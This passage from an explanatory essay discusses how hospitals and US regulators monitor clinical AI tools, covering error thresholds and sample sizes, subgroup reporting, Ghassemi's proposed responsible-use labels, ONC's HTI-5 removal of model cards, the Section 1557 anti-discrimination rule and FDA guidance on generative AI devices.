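For Liu and colleagues, monitoring begins before launch, when auditors measure a tool's baseline error rate. The hospital can compare later results with this baseline and use it to decide how closely to watch the tool. Tools that make frequent or dangerous errors in testing need closer monitoring.

The baseline is useful only if everyone keeps measuring performance the same way. *Why Health AI Implementations Fail* (Singh, 2024) gives the example of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose AUC was 0.63 for predicting onset but 0.80 if predictions up to three hours after onset also counted. By then, doctors may already have begun treatment. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the second would record a big improvement even though the model had not changed. Singh also co-wrote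 *Avoiding Common Failures in AI for Health and Medicine*, which *Cell* published in September 2026, according to Healthy ML.

Liu and colleagues also want staff to report near misses, errors that someone caught before they harmed a patient. A radiologist at one hospital may catch every fracture that a tool misses, while another hospital uses the same tool at night and nobody checks its results until morning. The second hospital can learn from the first only if the first reports errors that harmed no patients there.

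Every audit should end with a plan for the next one. Auditors need to score risks on the same scales each time, so that they can compare results, and to collect a record of what the developer has changed since the last audit. Between audits, the hospital monitors the tool against any hard stop threshold it has agreed to. Setting the threshold in advance means staff don't have to argue about whether a result is bad enough to stop using the tool.

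Instead of withdrawing a tool, a hospital can require a clinician to verify its outputs, either for all patients or only for groups in which the tool does worse. This may not fix the problem, because the clinician has to catch the errors, and Liu and colleagues list automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine, among the causes of poor performance in use.

Restricting the tool is possible when staff can recognise the affected patients before using it and have somewhere else to send them. A radiographer can divert a patient with a known bone deformity, but not one whose deformity first shows up on the X-ray. The alternative determines whether exclusion leads to the two-tier service that Liu and colleagues warn of. An experienced radiologist may give excluded patients better care than the tool would, but sending them to the back of an ordinary queue probably won't.

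If a department has reorganised its work around a tool, switching it off overnight can delay care for everyone. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to weigh that harm against the harm of continuing to use it.

### Forty cases a month

It is harder to know whether a tool has crossed the threshold. Suppose a hospital sets a minimum sensitivity of 90% and sees 40 patients with the disease in a month. The tool detects 34 of them, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 94%, so the true sensitivity could still be above the minimum.

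A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would detect 34 or fewer of 40 cases in about one month in five. If the hospital withdrew the tool after any such month, it would almost certainly do so within a year. But a tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would still detect at least 36 of the 40, and appear to meet the minimum, in about one month in thirteen.

If the monthly figure stayed at 85%, the hospital would need about five months, or 200 cases, before the whole interval fell below 90%. In that time the tool would miss 30 patients, 10 more than it would at the agreed minimum. For a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, collecting 200 would take 50 months, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

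For most tools, it would therefore make sense to require less evidence for an investigation than for withdrawal. One bad month could prompt someone to review the missed cases and check for a new scanner or a software update, while withdrawal would require either a longer record of poor performance or a single error severe enough to justify it. This is slower than the immediate removal that Liu and colleagues describe, and the delay would harm some patients. Immediate removal is safer when the old way of working is still available and nearly as good.

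All these calculations assume that the hospital knows it had 40 cases. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals often don't routinely collect the right answer for each patient once a tool is in use. Patients the tool flags usually get more tests, while those it clears may go home. If the hospital later learns about only two of the six patients the tool missed, it will record 34 detections out of 36 known cases, a sensitivity of 94%. The tool will seem comfortably above the minimum because the hospital doesn't know about the other four.

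When the right answers are missing, Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as registers of adverse events and feedback from users, and stating its limits clearly. A hospital could also have a specialist reread some of the X-rays that the tool cleared, but this takes a lot of work. If the 40 cases were among 1,000 X-rays and the tool flagged 100 X-rays, the six missed cases would be among the other 900, and the specialist would have to reread 150 on average to find one.

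Written output is even harder to check because there may be no single right answer. Many doctors now use software that listens to a visit and writes the notes, but according to Scientific American there was no standard for comparing what these tools produce. A Stanford team compared language models' summaries of patients' histories with what a physician would write, and found an error rate of 35% even in the best case. Current models may well do better, but a hospital that wants to know its own error rate would still have to pay clinicians to repeat some of the work the software was supposed to save them.

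### Who should do the watching?

Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share the monitoring. Developers would evaluate their systems periodically, much as manufacturers service scanners, and give hospitals a way to run their own tests. Hospitals would contribute information the developer can't see, such as how staff use the tool and what happens to patients afterwards. Staffing is the weak point, because an audit requires both clinical and computing skills. Medical schools don't teach these together, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that suitably trained clinicians are rare. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to be responsible for regular audits.

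*A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2022) proposes leaving most oversight to local bodies. Central regulators would handle systems that work without a clinician's review, those with a high potential for harm and those intended for national use. The paper argues that clinical AI needs local calibration, continuous monitoring and regular updates, and that no single organisation, including the FDA, has the expertise to oversee all of it.

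Local bodies are well placed to notice a new scanner or a change in how doctors use a tool, but they have trouble collecting enough cases. The group in the example that needed 50 months at one hospital would need only five if ten similar hospitals pooled their figures. However, the studies by Yang's and Salaudeen's teams both suggest that a tool can fail in one place, or for some patients, while the combined average looks fine. So hospitals would need to share results broken down by site and patient group, and some central body would have to make them count errors in the same way. This is a reason to involve a central body even for tools that the 2022 proposal would leave to local oversight.

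In 2026, the legal scholar Nicholson Price suggested random spot checks. These would cost much less than continuous monitoring, and a hospital or developer that doesn't know when a check is coming has a reason to keep its records in order. Spot checks are better at exposing common errors and neglected procedures than rare failures, which take many checks to find, just as the specialist rereading X-rays has to go through 150 to find one missed case.

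The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, gave the narrowest answer. In 2025 it proposed requiring checks only for devices with unpredictable output, which would spare developers of simple, stable tools a good deal of work. But if "predictable" means that the same input always produces the same output, the proposal would exempt image classifiers like those in the two Ghassemi studies. The error rates of those classifiers changed from one hospital to the next because the patients and images differed, even though the models stayed the same.

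A pilot in Utah shows how monitoring might be reduced as experience builds up. On October 5, 2026, the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

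The comparison with Liu and colleagues' scheme is the writer's own. The first 100 approvals can protect patients and supply a baseline error rate. After that, a review can still count mistakes, but a patient may already be using the wrong treatment. Even if physicians found no serious error in any of the 500 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. For a group that made up a tenth of the patients, perhaps those with dark skin, it could be as high as about 6%.

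That much uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. The stages Becker's describes depend on the number of patients treated. Under Liu and colleagues' approach, the state and the company would also agree on an error rate at which either the physician goes back to approving every prescription or the pilot stops.

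## What does Ghassemi want regulators to require, and how far do the rules go?

Utah approved those stages for a single product. Ghassemi wants federal regulators to set general rules that would require developers to disclose results by patient group, require AI systems to carry labels like those on prescription drugs, and extend oversight to simple risk scores. As of December 2026, the federal rule most like the label she proposes has only weeks left in force. The FDA has relaxed its policy on risk scores, and its main guidance on AI devices is still a draft.

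### Results for each patient group

Ghassemi and Mohamed put the request for subgroup results mildly, calling explicit requirements "a potential solution" where companies neglect minorities because regulators look at averages. For example, they write that the FDA "may require transparency around subgroup stratified model performance", both before and after deployment. They ask for disclosure but set no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. A product that missed more disease in women could stay on sale as long as its maker published the difference. Hospitals could then decide not to buy it, which is hard now because few published studies report results by group, as Walston's team found.

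The FDA already advises device makers to describe differences by gender, race or ethnicity in the labelling, but its guidance is not binding. In January 2025 it published a longer draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on managing AI devices throughout their life. The draft includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of a model in a standard format. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

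The FDA has finished one document on what happens after a device's release, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a developer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, so that it does not need a new application for each. This helps with changes the developer makes, but not with changes at the hospital, such as a new scanner. In September 2025, the agency also invited comments on how to measure devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Ghassemi wants regulators to take up these questions, but the request for comments does not require anyone to monitor devices.

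Ghassemi and Mohamed also want regulators to set clear rules for how health data "can and should be made publicly available for audit". They complain that some institutions cite patients' privacy when refusing researchers access, then sell the same data or keep it for their own research. A technical fix such as federated learning, which trains a model across hospitals without moving the records, does not help if a hospital's real reason for refusing is commercial. The federal transparency rules that followed covered what developers disclose about their products. An outside auditor who wants patients' records generally still has to persuade whoever holds them.

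### A label for a billing model

*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) proposes a responsible-use label modelled on the prescription-drug label. Ghassemi told MIT News that the label should make the time, place and manner of a model's intended use obvious. Time and place matter most for a model that predicts one outcome, while the important part for a flexible generative model is the manner, meaning which tasks the developer has tested it for.

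The table shows what a label might look like for Ghassemi's example, a model that turns clinical notes into billing codes. The two uses and the billing errors come from Ghassemi, the field for specific populations follows the standard drug label, and the other entries are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved usage | Drafting billing codes from a patient's clinical notes |
| Unapproved usage | Deciding which patients get a referral to a specialist |
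| Ingredients | 400,000 notes from two city hospitals, 2022 to 2024; no children's notes |
| Completed studies | Comparison with professional coders on 5,000 visits at a third hospital |
| Potential side effects | Overbills for some conditions and under-recognises others |
| Warnings and precautions | Untested on notes that dictation software wrote |
| Specific populations | Error rates by age, sex, race and type of insurance |
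| Adverse reactions | Faults that hospitals have reported since release |

Developers and the organisations deploying a model would write the first version of its label, using existing frameworks. The label's claims would then be validated before deployment, and Ghassemi suggests that many agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could be involved. A model not intended for use in practice would need only the disclosures of a good research paper. When MIT News asked how the labels would be enforced, Ghassemi did not mention a penalty for making false claims on a label or for ignoring an accurate one.

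Drug labels have a similar limit. The FDA restricts companies from promoting a drug for unapproved uses, but doctors may still prescribe it for those uses. If AI labels worked the same way, the developer could not advertise the billing model for referrals, but a hospital could still use it for referrals.

### The label that already exists

When Nsoesie and Ghassemi published their proposal, a federal rule was already introducing a similar label. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health-record software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, which the rule calls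 source attributes. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how its developer will maintain it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope use, the counterpart of Ghassemi's "unapproved usage".

ONC is now withdrawing the requirement, which moves federal policy on labels away from Ghassemi's position. In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to "fully remove" the model cards, along with 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, known as HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back much of the plan and removed only 14 criteria. The rule still removes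 the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The main effective date is December 27, 2026, and some parts follow on January 1.

ONC's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. This reflects a common objection to labels, that busy clinicians don't read them and developers fill them in as a formality. ONC's original rule lends some support to the second point. Hospitals often run one company's model inside another company's record system, and Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC decided not to require the record system to clearly indicate when the model developer's information was unavailable. A label could therefore meet the rule even if nothing flagged its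 blank fields.

The evidence that labels are useless is weak, though. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which is little time to demonstrate any benefit. Labels could also have readers other than clinicians at the bedside. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* describes earlier "model facts" labels written for frontline clinicians, and contrasts them with the plain-language Drug Facts labels for patients that over-the-counter medicines have carried since 1999. The people who choose a hospital's software could probably use the 31 attributes best, and they need to read the label only once, before they buy.

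Ghassemi also argues for labels in the MIT News interview on the grounds that developers who know they will have to disclose a model's training population will think harder about it beforehand, even if nobody reads the labels. She says she would not want to admit that she had trained a model only on conversations with male chatbot users. Her argument is plausible, but it depends on developers expecting somebody to check. Without the validation step she asks for, a careless developer could write a vague label.

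### Simple scores and the law against discrimination

In *Settling the Score on Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Hightower and Nsoesie (2024) argue that clinical risk scores need oversight too. They were responding to a rule that the HHS Office for Civil Rights issued in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the law's ban on discrimination in health care. The rule prohibits hospitals and other providers from using "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the tools use AI, to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

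Ghassemi told MIT News that the rule was "an important step forward" and should lead to fairer versions of the non-AI tools already in use. The scores matter because 65% of US physicians use decision support tools every month.

The rule's ban on discrimination covers every tool, but the duty to look for problems is narrower. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) explain in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* that providers have to regularly monitor only those tools that take race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input, and make reasonable efforts to reduce any discrimination from their use.

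The rule's focus on tools that use race as an input suits older risk scores, which Ghassemi and Mohamed note use racial identity in fields from cardiology to obstetrics. But a chest X-ray model can miss more disease in one group without anyone entering the patient's race. The rule would also have missed one of the best-known cases of bias in medical software, an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. It discriminated against Black patients although race was not an input. La Cava and colleagues would rather have hospitals audit tools in areas where health outcomes are already known to be unequal. They warn that the present rule may encourage hospitals to prefer tools that leave race out, even when those tools work less well.

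Complying is also hard because measures of fairness conflict. Suppose a tool predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. In one group of 1,000 patients, 200 will need one, and in another group of 1,000, 500 will. The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, flagging 80% of the patients who need a bed and 20% of those who do not:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a bed | 200 | 500 |
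| Correct flags | 160 | 400 |
| False flags | 160 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 80% |

A doctor could fairly complain that a flag is much less reliable for a patient in group A. Raising the threshold for group A would make its flags more reliable, but the tool would then miss more people in that group who need a bed. La Cava and colleagues point out that more data or separate models cannot remove this conflict when the groups need beds at different rates; only a perfect predictor would avoid it. The rule does not specify which kind of error counts as discrimination. La Cava and colleagues suggest choosing the measure according to the harm, so if misses are the greater danger, the tool should have as few as possible in every group.

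The rule also covers groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as older Black women, and these groups often have too few patients to compare reliably. La Cava's team divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a large Boston hospital by sex, race, age and language, which gave 270 groups. They estimated that detecting a difference between outcome rates of 20% and 50% takes at least 175 patients per group. About 65% of the groups defined by all four characteristics were big enough for that, but only 20% were big enough to detect a difference between 40% and 50%. The data covered eight years, so a small hospital would have far fewer groups that were big enough.

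The rule was still in force when La Cava and colleagues wrote. In 2024 Hightower told MIT News that regulating risk scores would be "particularly challenging" under the incoming Trump administration, because of its emphasis on deregulation and its opposition to the Affordable Care Act. Repealing the rule would be slow, because HHS would have to propose a new one and take comments, a process that took nearly two years for the original. Courts had so far blocked only the rule's protections for transgender people. But HHS can change how it interprets and enforces the rule without rewriting it. Patients can also sue, though La Cava and colleagues doubt that private suits would make up for government inaction.

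HTI-5 makes compliance harder for hospitals. ONC's source attributes included whether a tool uses specific demographic data, which a hospital needs to know to decide which tools it has to monitor. A hospital that buys a predictive tool from another company will soon have to ask for that information, and it will still be legally responsible for any discrimination.

The FDA has meanwhile relaxed its oversight of risk scores. Its revised guidance on decision support, issued on January 6, 2026, replaced the stricter 2022 version. Software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history can now count as a non-device, according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Adding unvalidated inputs or predicting an imminent event would still make it a device. The FDA will also not enforce device rules against some tools that give a single recommendation,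 if only one option is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

A doctor could work out a published formula with five inputs by hand, so exempting it is reasonable if the only question is whether the doctor can follow it. But Kohane said such scores are only as good as the data behind them, and following the arithmetic does not show whether those data were representative. The FDA also removed its discussion of automation bias and of how little time a doctor has to decide, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Both had counted towards treating software as a device. Removing them seems harder to defend, because they were also the reasons for doubting that a doctor's review is a sufficient safety check.

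### Generative AI

Ghassemi and four co-authors turned to generative models in a comment, *Computational challenges arising in algorithmic fairness and health equity with generative AI* (Suriyakumar, Zink and colleagues, 2025). The federal rules fit these models poorly. The Section 1557 duty, for instance, depends on whether a tool takes race or sex as an input. A language model that reads clinical notes takes in whatever they contain, normally including the patient's sex and age and sometimes their race, so a hospital could argue either way about whether it has to monitor the model.

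The FDA's 2025 request for comments on real-world performance had already covered devices that use generative AI. On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper specifically about them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* summarises the discussion paper's main ideas. Requirements would rise with a product's clinical significance and with how independently it acts. Before release, a product would go through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. After release, monitoring might have to cover both the device and the general-purpose model it runs on, which another company may supply.

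These ideas are closer to Ghassemi's position than anything else the agency has published since 2024. The clinical step fits the 2026 benchmarks paper's argument that test scores alone do not justify deployment. How close the final policy comes will depend on what "clinical confirmation" involves, which could range from a large trial to a few doctors reviewing old cases. The agency has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and plans to draft guidance by September 2027.

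### Cost, delay and an overstretched FDA

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's plan to consider both autonomy and the consequences of an error. But it warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 decision support guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, also objected to heavier regulation because they thought the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

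Ghassemi and Mohamed come closest to replying when they say that fast iteration has to be weighed against the high level of evidence that clinical use requires, and that medicine may need slower studies. They accept some delay in exchange for evidence, but they do not offer a way to tell when the delay outweighs the benefit of more evidence, for example when a tool is cheap, low-risk and probably better than current practice. Labels would cause less delay than device review, but they would still cause some because Ghassemi demands validation before deployment.

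Costs also weigh more heavily on small organisations. Walston's team estimates that comparing a tuberculosis detector in men and women could take about 2,800 people. That study would cost much the same whether the developer sells to two hospitals or 200, so a subgroup requirement would favour big companies. Small hospitals have a similar problem with the Section 1557 rule. The Office for Civil Rights assumed that an organisation could review all its tools for discrimination in one hour, but La Cava and colleagues point out that experts took ten months to review a single kidney-function formula with two variables. They propose a standard implementation guide, with lighter requirements for providers with few resources.

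Pennic's figure of $1.55 billion in savings from HTI-5 covers the whole package of deregulation, so it is a poor measure of what labels cost. Ghassemi does not discuss costs in the MIT News interview about labels. The best answer in Ghassemi's work may be her 2022 request with Mohamed for rules on opening data to auditors, although they did not offer it as a reply to this objection. If a small developer could test its product on shared, well-labelled records from many hospitals, it would not have to recruit 2,800 people itself.

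The FDA has been slow to finish a single guidance document, which gives some reason to doubt that it could take on the far bigger job of reviewing thousands of risk scores. It planned to publish its draft guidance on AI devices by September 2024 but published it in January 2025, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The final version may not appear until September 2027.

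Lack of capacity is only part of the explanation. The agency issued its January 2026 decision support guidance without requesting public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*), and the commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". The agency can act quickly when its leaders want a change. Ghassemi suggests that many HHS agencies could validate labels. That would spread the work, but it requires agencies that want to do it, and ONC has chosen to end the label rule it already had.
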